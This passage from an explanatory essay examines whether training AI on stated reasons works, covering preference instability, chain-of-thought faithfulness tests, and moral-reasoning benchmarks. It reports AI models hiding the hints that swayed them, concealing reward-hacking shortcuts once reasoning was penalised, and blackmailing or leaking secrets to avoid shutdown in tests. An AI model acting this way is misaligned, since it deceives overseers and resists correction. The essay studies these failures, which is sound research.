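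Some people were also still forming their preferences during the interviews. Four of the 20 changed an opinion they had already expressed, and six lacked confidence in their decisions, some because they wanted more information about the patients. A developer who recorded only their first choices would have treated those choices as settled. But the interviews rely on what people said about their own thinking, so the thresholds may partly simplify how they actually decided. It is reassuring that Morris and colleagues found many departures from the weighted sum in people's choices, without relying on their explanations.

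### Choices that depend on the question

People's choices can depend on how a researcher asks, which weakens the case for ignoring their explanations whenever the two conflict. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small win and the other with a small chance of a large win. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott doubted the result and tried to eliminate it in 1979 by using real money and stricter controls, but it persisted.

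Wording can have a similar effect. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that people choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than a 10% death rate, although the two mean the same thing.

Eldar Shafir, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky proposed in 1993 that people often decide by looking for reasons, and that the question they are asked affects which reasons they find. In one of Shafir's experiments, people read about two parents in a custody dispute. One was average in every way. The other had a close relationship with the child and a good income, but travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. When asked who should get custody, 64% chose the second parent, and when asked who should be denied it, 55% chose the same parent. The explanation was that people look for strengths when they award something and weaknesses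 when they deny it.

This evidence has not held up well. In 2021, Subramanya Prasad Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people. Two problems gave results similar to the original, two gave opposite results, and four showed no effect. People may still build preferences from the reasons that come to mind, but this way of showing it is unreliable.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in two datasets of human judgements about AI. In one exchange, a user said "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. One rater scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave the highest possible harm score to a request for help bypassing a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and a zero to an equivalent request worded differently.

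Most ratings were more consistent than these. When people rated two requests with the same meaning, their scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. These figures cover only three pairs of requests, and they concern numerical scores, which Christiano and colleagues found harder for people to give consistently than comparisons.

The errors didn't simply cancel out, though. The less consistent half of the raters scored harm about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. In 18.6% of cases, leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful. The researchers didn't test whether leaving them out produced a better reward model, and a rater who sees less harm isn't necessarily wrong.

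A developer may not notice when many recorded choices are wrong. Wu reversed some of the choices in a large dataset and trained reward models on the result. With 10% of the choices reversed, a small reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, even though the model changed which answer it scored higher in 11% of comparisons. People are most likely to be unsure of their reasons when a choice is close, and when Wu reversed the closest 30% of choices, the reward models learned almost nothing. Reversing the clearest 30% did much less damage.

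### Answering for the decision or for its result

Research on accountability suggests that people also make better judgements when they know in advance that they will have to justify their method. In 1996, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates compared people who expected to do this with people who expected to answer only for their accuracy. Having to justify the method improved judgements, while answering only for accuracy tended to make them more erratic.

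Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability in 1999 and concluded that it helps only under certain conditions. People think more carefully if they learn before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. They tend to agree with the audience if they know what it thinks, and to defend their decision if they have already committed to it.

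In a later study, published in 2017, Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be held accountable for their accuracy, their reasoning or both during a ten-month tournament. Those held accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those held accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. However, the reasoning group shared more useful knowledge with others. Forecasters held accountable for both made better forecasts than those held accountable for reasoning alone.

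Unlike forecasters, people who judge moral advice never find out whether they were right, so Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's result is more relevant to them. If a developer paid them for agreeing with the majority, they would have a known audience to please. It would be safer to tell them beforehand that they will have to explain some of their choices, without revealing which answers the developer prefers.

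### When to ask for reasons, and whom to ask

Asking people for their reasons before they choose encourages care but may push them towards whatever is easiest to describe. If the question comes afterwards, it can't influence the choice, but it invites people to defend what they chose. According to *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, several studies suggest that people come to like an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it. Even an honest explanation may therefore exaggerate how clear the choice was.

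Whether people should give their reasons before or after choosing depends on the question. Wu suggests having people state their criteria before they choose. This makes sense for moral or medical advice, where a good answer should rest on reasons that people can state and defend. For tone, humour or style, a developer would probably do better to record a quick choice first and ask for the reason straight afterwards, while both replies are still visible. The developer could also have some people choose without giving reasons. If their choices differed from everyone else's, the difference would probably be due to asking for reasons.

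Collecting more reasons won't correct an error that many people share. Suppose 100 people prefer the same reply, 60 because it flatters them and 40 because it is fair. If half of the 60 say they chose it for its fairness, 70 people will give fairness as their reason and 30 will give flattery. With 1,000 people the split would be 700 to 300, and the developer would be more confident in the wrong conclusion that most people chose the reply for its fairness. The developer would discover the mistake by asking people to choose between a fair but blunt reply and a flattering but unfair one.

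Developers also can't easily tell in advance whose reasons to trust. In the studies by Morris and colleagues, people's accuracy ranged from near-perfect to worse than chance, and those who considered themselves insightful were no more accurate than others. Ghafouri and colleagues found that background, politics and personality barely predicted who would rate inconsistently. Subject knowledge may help, as it did in Wilson's research, but a developer still has to check each person's reasons against their choices.

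That check could take fairly little work. The developer could repeat a few comparisons to see whether the person is consistent, then add some in which the stated reason and the most likely alternative favor different options. If the choices contradict the stated reason, the developer would have to ask the person whether they stand by the choices or the reason, as with the hiring manager.

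## Whether the reasons a model gives are the ones it acts on

A developer can test whether a model acts on its stated reasons by changing one fact in the question and seeing whether the answer changes as those reasons imply. The same test works on people, but it is easier with a model, which can answer the question again with no memory of the first attempt. Researchers who do this find that models often change an answer because of something their written reasoning never mentions. In those cases, rewarding good reasoning may improve what the model writes without changing how it decides.

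### Planting a hint

The standard test of faithfulness plants a hint in a question and looks for it in the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it in four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The model answers the same question again, this time with a hint that favours one of the wrong options. For example, the hint might mention that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
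3. If the model switches to the option in the hint, the researcher counts the answer as influenced.
4. A grader reads the written reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

Suppose the hint changes 30 answers out of 100, and the reasoning acknowledges it in 21 of those 30. The faithfulness rate is 21/30, or 70%. The rate excludes the other 70 answers because the hint didn't change them.

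In the expense case, the hint could be a remark that nobody in the office likes the colleague. If the chatbot then switched to advising the user to report the colleague but discussed only company policy, its reasoning would be unfaithful. Openly weighing the dislike would make its reasoning faithful but its advice no better.

Miles Turpin and colleagues planted cues like these in 2023 and found that models followed them but gave other reasons for their answers. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test on reasoning models. According to Young, when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so looking thorough was not evidence that an argument was faithful.

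Young used similar hints on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size explained little of the difference. Two models, both with 32 billion parameters, had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

These rates are much higher than the ones from 2025, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the grader accepted more as an acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed. The table shows how much the rate can depend on the grader.

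| What the hint claimed about the wrong option | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to a keyword search backed by three AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question's data lists it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
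| Somebody found it by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword search counted any mention of the professor, while Claude judged whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. A model might mention the professor, write that it will solve the problem independently, and then reach the professor's answer anyway. That reasoning would pass the keyword search but could fail Claude's stricter test.

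By Claude's count, models were most open about being influenced by hints that involved breaking rules and least open about being influenced by social pressure. This is a bad sign for moral advice, where a chatbot will more often encounter pressure from users with strong opinions than hints that involve breaking rules.

Some of the changed answers may have been coincidences, since Young asked each question only once without a hint. Reasoning that acknowledges a hint may also misrepresent everything else that went into the answer. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested the rest of the reasoning more directly, by cutting it short, adding mistakes to it or rewording it. If a model gives the same answer after researchers add a mistake to a crucial step, it probably wasn't relying on that step. The models relied on their reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

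For some structured problems, developers can guarantee faithfulness by having the model translate the question into a computer program and using the program's output as the answer. The delivery robot's rules also guaranteed faithfulness. But a request for advice about a colleague is too open-ended to turn into a program.

Bowen Baker and colleagues argue that written reasoning can be highly informative even when it isn't fully faithful. A developer watching for dangerous behaviour needs the reasoning to reveal it often enough to be worth reading, but doesn't need a complete account of how the model reached each answer. The o3 models that Højmark and colleagues studied arguably met this requirement. A developer who wants to train on reasons needs more faithful reasoning, because training on reasons that played no part in the answer has no clear effect on the next answer.

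### When training changes only the text

Suppose a developer notices that a model takes forbidden shortcuts in coding tasks and that its reasoning mentions them. An obvious remedy is to penalise any reasoning that mentions a shortcut. The table shows invented rewards for one task.

| What the model does | Reward for the result | Penalty on the reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
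| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The penalty makes an honest attempt more rewarding than a shortcut the model discloses, as the developer intended. But a shortcut the model doesn't disclose is more rewarding than either. If the model ever takes one, training will make undisclosed shortcuts more common, and the developer will lose the evidence that revealed the problem.

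Google came across a real example by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released.

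During training, the model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less in its reasoning, measured by how often related words appeared, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned at all would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who tracked the wording alone would have concluded that the model had improved a lot, when it was getting worse.

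Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The evidence comes from one small run, so the exact percentages may not apply to other models. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The incident is a serious problem for process feedback outside mathematics. A careful grader can catch a false step in a calculation however the model words it. But in the expense case, a grader who marked down every mention of popularity could end up with a chatbot that never mentions popularity and still recommends whatever will be popular.

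Reasoning can also be unfaithful when training doesn't grade it. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning in settings where models could earn reward by exploiting hints. The models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. In the ordinary hint test, training on outcomes made reasoning somewhat more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

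Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, studied similar early improvements across several families of models trained on automatically checked answers. The improvements depended heavily on the training data, especially its variety and whether it included practice in following instructions. Getting better at reasoning tasks did not make the models' reasoning more revealing. They attribute the gains mainly to more predictable responses and closer attention to the request, rather than to answers depending more on the reasoning. Written reasoning can therefore become more informative without having more influence on the answers.

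Two developments could make written reasoning less useful in future. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, and that nobody knew this at its release because the relevant test did not exist yet. The other development is reasoning that is never written down, which people can't judge. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth to do some of its thinking outside the usual written sequence.

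### Private reasoning and explanations to users

Advocates of feedback on reasons can reply that the Google incident concerns a model's chain of thought, which serves as its working notes, rather than the explanations it writes for users. A developer could grade only the explanations, so that the chain of thought remains useful as evidence.

This reply has some force because an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. If a chatbot points out that the colleague may have made an honest mistake, the user can check whether that is plausible and act on it. The reason is just as good if the chatbot based its recommendation on popularity. But the user would be wrong to use the explanation to predict what the chatbot will recommend next time.

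A model's private reasoning can differ greatly from the answer it shows users. Young searched for keywords related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the private reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. The figures were 93.0% and 0.0% for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, and 95.5% and 72.5% for DeepSeek-R1.

Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they know about the hints. That may be too strong, since the models' instructions were to select an answer, not to explain what had influenced them. A student who ticks a box in an exam without explaining the choice isn't hiding anything. The keyword search was also fairly crude. Still, someone who relied on a chatbot's answer would want to know that it had come from a supposed professor's opinion, and most of the answers left this out.

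Another study, by Keenan Samway and colleagues, suggests that the moral arguments can differ too. They analysed the reasons that more than 50 models gave in 640 versions of the trolley problem, in which somebody must decide whom to save from a runaway vehicle. According to the summary in MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, the models appealed more to duties when reasoning before the decision and more to consequences when explaining it afterwards. A person who approved of one of these explanations might therefore have approved of an argument that played little part in the decision.

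A developer could check the explanation against the model's private reasoning. If the reasoning is mostly about the user's popularity and the explanation mentions only fairness, something is wrong. It is safer to use this comparison to test the finished model than to reward explanations that match the reasoning. With such a reward, the model could score higher by making its private reasoning more presentable, which would recreate the problem at Google.

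A developer who never grades the notes may still influence them, because the same model writes both texts, and habits it learns in one could spread to the other. This spread can be beneficial. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on examples that explained an assistant's values to the user, its actions improved as well as its words. But the model learned from those examples by imitation, so the result doesn't show that rewarding good explanations would have the same effect.

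### Moral performance and moral competence

A model that gives good moral advice may be responding to what matters in the situation or imitating answers that people have approved of in similar cases. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues address this problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They define moral performance as the ability to produce morally appropriate answers, and moral competence as the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Kant's shopkeeper, who treats customers fairly only out of self-interest, would show moral performance without moral competence.

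Competence and faithfulness are easy to confuse. A chatbot that recommended the quiet word because the error might be innocent, but never gave that reason, would be competent but unfaithful. If it openly recommended whatever was popular, it would be faithful, but its reasoning would be poor. Learning from a model's stated reasons requires the model to be both competent and faithful.

Performance is hard to tell from competence partly because models are trained on so much text. In an interview with UAB Reporter (2026), Joshua May, one of the philosophers on the *Nature* paper, explains that models have effectively memorised existing moral test questions and the experts' commentary on them, so a model can give an excellent answer to a famous dilemma without working anything out. May and the other researchers recommend new questions that are hard to answer well by guessing. One of their examples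 involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother, a case that few people will have discussed.

They also recommend asking the same question in different forms. In one earlier study, models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether the format was multiple choice or a short written reply. A competent adviser would ignore the format but respond to facts that matter. In May's example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference.

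May doesn't think current AI systems are morally competent but accepts that future ones might be. Haas and colleagues recognise that no test can settle which considerations are relevant everywhere, because moral norms vary between cultures. May and the other researchers suggest that developing tests for different cultures may require an international effort.

### What moral tests have measured

Studies of language models' moral abilities have tested verdicts more often than reasoning. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluated these abilities, published from 2020 to mid-2025. All but one asked models for verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference answer. Only 33 asked for justifications, and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning.

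None of the 69 tested whether a model's justifications were the real basis of its verdicts. Snoswell and colleagues consider this a serious gap, because a justification is useful only if the model would treat the same consideration as equally binding in similar cases. If a chatbot says that people deserve a hearing before anyone reports them, its users should be able to rely on it to apply that principle to a colleague they dislike. The 2026 paper *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* has since begun to fill the gap, finding mismatches between some models' moral arguments and their chosen actions.

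Snoswell and colleagues would judge an agent by whether it is reasonable instead of whether its verdicts are correct. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them adequately, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. Two good advisers could therefore disagree about the expense claim, but an adviser would fail the standard if it recommended framing the colleague for fraud or changed its advice whenever the user rephrased the question.

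Almost all the tests in the survey also made the task easier by giving the model a short scenario with the morally relevant facts already picked out. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model. An assistant with access to a company's email would have to notice for itself the one message, among thousands about meetings and invoices, showing that the expense claim was an honest mistake.

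Kilov and colleagues tested this ability by comparing six models with non-experts and professional philosophers on five skills: identifying the relevant features of a case, weighing them, connecting them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgement and noticing when more information was needed. The models generally did better than the non-experts on standard short scenarios. The researchers then wrote scenarios that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than people at identifying those features.

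According to MINT Lab, GPT-4o outscored non-experts on four of the five skills in the first experiment, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ability to identify relevant features dropped sharply in the second. Both models are several generations old, and newer ones may be much better at finding a fact in a long document. The results are still a useful warning about test design, because the same models looked better or worse than people depending on who had sorted the facts.

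Testers could combine these methods with a faithfulness test. In the expense case, a tester could bury messages proving that the error was deliberate in a long email thread, then ask the chatbot for advice and a justification. The tester would then remove the messages and ask again. If the chatbot first cited the messages as its reason for recommending a report, then suggested a private conversation once they were gone, the stated reason probably did affect its advice. If it recommended a report both times, the advice was probably based on something else.

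### Grading the reasoning itself

The largest test of moral reasoning, *MOREBENCH*, grades what models write before they reach a recommendation. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for its 1,000 scenarios. The scenarios include everyday questions, such as whether to eat an unappetising meal a friend cooked out of kindness, and cases where an AI agent has to act on its own. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for a seriously harmful feature, to +3, for an essential one.

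The criteria cover whether the reasoning identifies the relevant considerations, proceeds clearly, weighs the considerations logically, offers practical help and avoids harmful advice. The researchers graded 14 models. In the detailed results, the models met an average of 81.1% of the criteria for avoiding harm but only 47.9% of those for logical weighing. Both averages in the paper's discussion are slightly lower.

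These scores correlated only weakly with general ability, as measured by tests of mathematics, programming and broad knowledge, and by users' preferences between chatbots. The correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216. The researchers conclude that such tests can't predict how well a model reasons about morality, but with only 14 models, a moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected.

The scores also depended on how much the models wrote. In the five families with models of different sizes, the largest model never scored highest, but when the researchers adjusted for length, it did in four of the five. They suggest that larger models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down, while smaller ones spell out steps that earn marks. If so, some models lose marks for leaving out considerations they had taken into account. For some commercial models, the researchers could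 grade only a summary of the reasoning, so those scores are even less direct evidence of what the model did.

The correlation between the quality of each model's private reasoning and that of its final response was 0.47 after adjusting for length and 0.21 without the adjustment. Neither was statistically significant. A developer therefore can't safely assume that a model with thoughtful private reasoning will give thoughtful advice, or the reverse.

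Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that *MOREBENCH* underestimates the models. They gave models the experts' task of writing grading criteria for a scenario. Three leading models wrote criteria that covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the content of the experts' criteria. When the same models were asked to analyse the scenarios instead, their answers covered 68.2% to 71.9%. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the models can identify more of the relevant considerations than their ordinary answers include. A good answer also requires selecting and organising considerations, so leaving some out isn't necessarily a mistake.

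In their own results, a model with only 3 billion parameters covered 81.2% of the experts' content, not far behind the leading models, which is a reason for some caution about this measure. Either very small models understand moral problems nearly as well as large ones, or a long list of plausible considerations will match most of what an expert writes. A model that can list the right considerations may also ignore them when it acts. The chatbot in the expense case might list "the error may be innocent" as a criterion and still recommend whatever is popular.

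### Whether experts agree about reasons

People who favour grading reasons often hope that experts will agree about good reasoning even where they disagree about verdicts. *MOREBENCH* offers some support for this. Two experts independently judged whether models' responses met each rubric criterion, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.75, which is high on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The rubrics also gave similar scores to well-argued cases for opposite conclusions.

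But the experts agreed on a fairly narrow question. Similarly, two history teachers might agree that an essay mentions the Treaty of Versailles but disagree about whether a good essay has to mention it. In *MOREBENCH*, one expert wrote each rubric and another reviewed and edited it, so the published agreement doesn't show how similar two rubrics would have been if the experts had written them independently.

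Zhu and Lazar found signs that models' scores depend heavily on how the criteria are chosen and worded. They judged that 44% of the experts' rubrics broke the benchmark's rule about how general criteria should be. Rewriting those rubrics to follow the rule raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points, although the models' answers hadn't changed. Even when an expert's criterion and a model's criterion made the same moral point, the same responses met the expert's version less often.

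Models also raised many considerations that the experts had left out. Across 100 scenarios and 11 models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 considerations that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in an expert's. Some of the models' additions may be trivial, and the count relied partly on another AI model's judgement. But moral problems have so many sides that a list of about 20 criteria inevitably leaves out something another careful person would include.

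The people who marked steps in Uesato and colleagues' mathematics experiment often disagreed too, even though each problem had a correct answer. For moral reasoning, a developer would need to measure disagreement separately for the verdict, the considerations a good answer should mention and the weight each consideration deserves. Two experts could independently write down all three for the expense case. They might both recommend a private conversation and mention the chance of an honest mistake, but disagree about whether the company's right to accurate accounts deserves one point or three.

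## Whether teaching reasons carries over to new situations

A developer can't show a model every situation it will face. Suppose a chatbot has learned from examples to recommend speaking privately to a colleague whose expense claim looks wrong. If a user then describes clear evidence of fraud, the examples don't settle whether the same advice applies. A chatbot that has also learned the reason for the advice, that the error may be innocent, has a basis for changing it.

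Experiments published in 2026 suggest that teaching a model reasons can improve its behaviour in situations very unlike its training examples, sometimes far more than good examples alone. But a few later examples that favour a different motive can reverse this improvement.

### Why good habits may not be enough

In *Normative conflicts and shallow AI alignment*, Millière (2025) argues that training on people's preferences gives models only shallow dispositions. Developers usually want a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these norms can conflict. Millière borrows the philosopher W. D. Ross's distinction between a duty that other duties can outweigh and what a person ought to do after weighing everything. The earlier example of the dinner promise and the drowning child illustrates this distinction.

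People often settle such conflicts by thinking about them. An employee asked to bend a security rule so that a colleague can meet a deadline may feel pressure to help, but can consider what would happen if they refused and whether there is a safer way to help. According to Millière, preference training instead rewards particular responses to particular kinds of request. A model trained to refuse one dangerous request will usually refuse similar ones. When a new request triggers two conflicting habits, its wording determines which one the model follows. Developers then correct each failure as they discover it, without fixing the cause.

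Millière thinks that to really deliberate, a model would have to notice conflicts between norms in unfamiliar settings, judge how much each norm matters there, resolve the conflict in a principled way and then act on its conclusion. General reasoning ability is not enough. In Millière's tests, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes mentioned a safety concern in its written reasoning, but the concern made little difference to its answer.

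An obvious objection is that people also give in to pressure and manipulation. Millière agrees, but replies that people mostly fail when they are rushed or overloaded, and that these limits don't apply to AI systems. It is unclear whether preference training has to be shallow, because the models in the paper are now old and their failures don't prove that more varied training on conduct would fail too. Millière also defines alignment by how a system behaves, so a model with habits good enough to handle every conflict would count as aligned whether or not it deliberated. Only experiments can show whether teaching reasons gets a model closer to behaving that way than training on conduct does.

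### Good conduct with and without an explanation

Anthropic had a practical reason to run such an experiment. In fictional tests, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of their safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, but in the tests they acted as agents with tools such as email.

Kutasov and colleagues first generated about 10,000 examples in which an assistant had a strong goal and an unethical way of achieving it, much as in the tests, and kept only those in which it resisted. Training on these examples produced only the small improvement described earlier.

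The researchers then had a model write new responses with extra instructions, such as opposing deception, being open about uncertainty and leaving final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training, so the trained model learned only from the responses. The assistant again resisted in every example, but it now discussed its ethics more often instead of just ignoring the temptation. This training brought misconduct down to about 3%.

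In another dataset, the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asked the assistant for advice. Claude drafted each reply, then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote the reply to fit the constitution better. The table compares the results. A token is a word or part of a word.

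| Training examples | Approximate size | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra examples | None | 22% |
| Assistant resists temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Assistant resists and discusses its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Assistant advises users on their dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewrite | Not stated | 19% |

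The advice set did as well as a dataset 28 times its size, although none of its conversations put the assistant itself in a dilemma. In one test, the model learned that an employee was about to shut it down and found evidence that he was having an affair. Models that chose blackmail often called it an ethical grey area and then cited their goal to justify it. After training on the advice, the model considered five options, rejected blackmail as manipulative and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate decision by the company.

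The explanations in these training sets were for the user, not part of a chain of thought. Learning to give them improved the model's conduct, but this does not show that the explanations describe how the model decides.

### Other explanations for the improvement

Similarity between the training examples and the tests can explain some of these results. The examples of an assistant resisting temptation closely resembled the tests, and training on them did not reduce misconduct in a broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such examples, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Similarity does not explain the advice set's results well, because its conversations looked very different from the tests. The model trained on them also did best in the broader assessment.

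The quality of the responses is harder to rule out as an explanation. The advice set barely helped without the final rewrite, even though those replies also came from a model instructed to follow the constitution and probably contained reasons too. If so, including reasons did little by itself, and the quality of the reasons or of the advice mattered more. The rewrite could have improved both, along with the tone. A cleaner experiment would keep every recommendation the same and change only the explanation, and would include a version whose explanations were equally long and polished but irrelevant.

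The training may also have changed what the model has learned about how AIs behave. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model relies on what it learned in pre-training, including science fiction about dangerous machines. Misconduct was more common when the AI in a test had a name other than Claude. Training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs made misconduct less common, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In another experiment, training on such stories and a large set of documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories often described a character's reasons as well as its actions, so these results don't cleanly separate the two explanations.

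Some improvements involved no new reasons. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations, misconduct fell faster during training, even though the model never needed the tools. They conclude that variety also matters, and that explanations work best when combined with demonstrations.

OpenAI has evidence that the effects of rewarding good conduct can also carry over widely. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of training on traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction into ordinary reinforcement learning. They did not first train the model on documents about those traits. Their model did better on 44 of 53 other tests, including tests of deception and reward hacking, than a model that had the same amount of training without the trait data.

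The researchers then restricted the trait data to conversations about health. The model still improved on tests unrelated to health, and it was also harder to push into harmful behaviour with hostile instructions. This suggests that training on conduct can produce more than narrow habits, but one of the rewarded traits was the model's ability to explain its own thinking, so the rewards did not depend on conduct alone. The Anthropic and OpenAI experiments also used different models and tests, so they can't show which method works better.

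### The same examples with different reasons

A more direct way to test whether reasons matter is to keep the examples the same and change only the reasons. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this with preferences about cheese in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of a small language model on identical conversations in which an assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Those preferences could come from valuing affordable things or from liking things associated with America, just as the choices in the business plan example could come from valuing brevity or honesty.

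Before this training, each copy had learned from a large collection of invented documents about how the model was supposed to behave and why. One collection explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by attachment to America. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not on cheese showed the values less strongly. The cheese training therefore strengthened the values, and the documents determined which value the model inferred from the cheese examples.

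Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem. They tested models as company email agents that discovered they might be replaced and could prevent it by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The models trained first on documents explaining why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means, then on short conversations that demonstrated the intended values. Misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on only the documents or only the conversations reduced it much less.

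The documents also let the models do about as well with 40 to 60 times fewer demonstrations, when those demonstrations were conversations without written reasoning. This advantage may shrink with enough data. When the researchers trained one of the models on up to 80,000 conversations that included written reasoning, it approached zero misconduct with or without the documents.

Li and colleagues then compared three documents that contained the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into many more detailed rules. The explanations and the detailed rules both reduced misconduct, but the explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify causing harm. One model did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. For the other model,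 the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

A developer who can foresee the difficult cases can therefore reasonably add more detail instead of explaining the reasons. For the expense claim, the developer could add a rule that deliberate errors should be reported. An explanation is more useful for a case the developer missed, such as a colleague who has already admitted the mistake to the finance department. A model that understood why a private word with the colleague was recommended could work out that it was no longer much needed.

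A reader commenting on *Model Spec Midtraining* raised a different worry, that a model which already has a sense of its own identity might treat such documents as descriptions of what its developers want to see and merely play along. One of the researchers replied that the method normally comes before a model learns that it is an assistant. But in the tests of misconduct, the researchers had applied it to models already trained as assistants. The researcher who replied also accepted that a capable model might later work out that the documents were artificial.

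### How later training can override a taught motive

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that a motive taught through documents can be surprisingly easy to dislodge. They invented a job in which a model chooses one of five ships for a trading voyage. One version of the model trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both then trained on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice of ship.

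The documents made a large difference when the researchers later offered choices where the two motives conflicted. The model taught the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model taught to maximise profit chose profit 92% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training but replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that clearly favoured the opposite motive, those rates fell to 13% and 46%.

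The model that had largely stopped following the charter could still state its rules. In conversation, its answers endorsed the charter about as often as those of the model that still followed it. A developer who tested the training by asking the model about its values would have missed the change in its behavior.

The charter also carried over only partly to rules that the examples left out. In one experiment, the examples demonstrated five of the seven rules. The larger of two models followed the other two rules 53% of the time if it had read about the charter and 19% if it had not. For the smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit was smaller when the documents described these two rules in general terms without showing anyone applying them. This is discouraging because developers teach reasons in order to cover what the examples leave out.

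The charter had much less influence when the researchers replaced imitation of examples with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task. A model that wrote out its reasoning sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the more profitable ship anyway, so it did not meet Millière's requirement that a model act on its conclusions.

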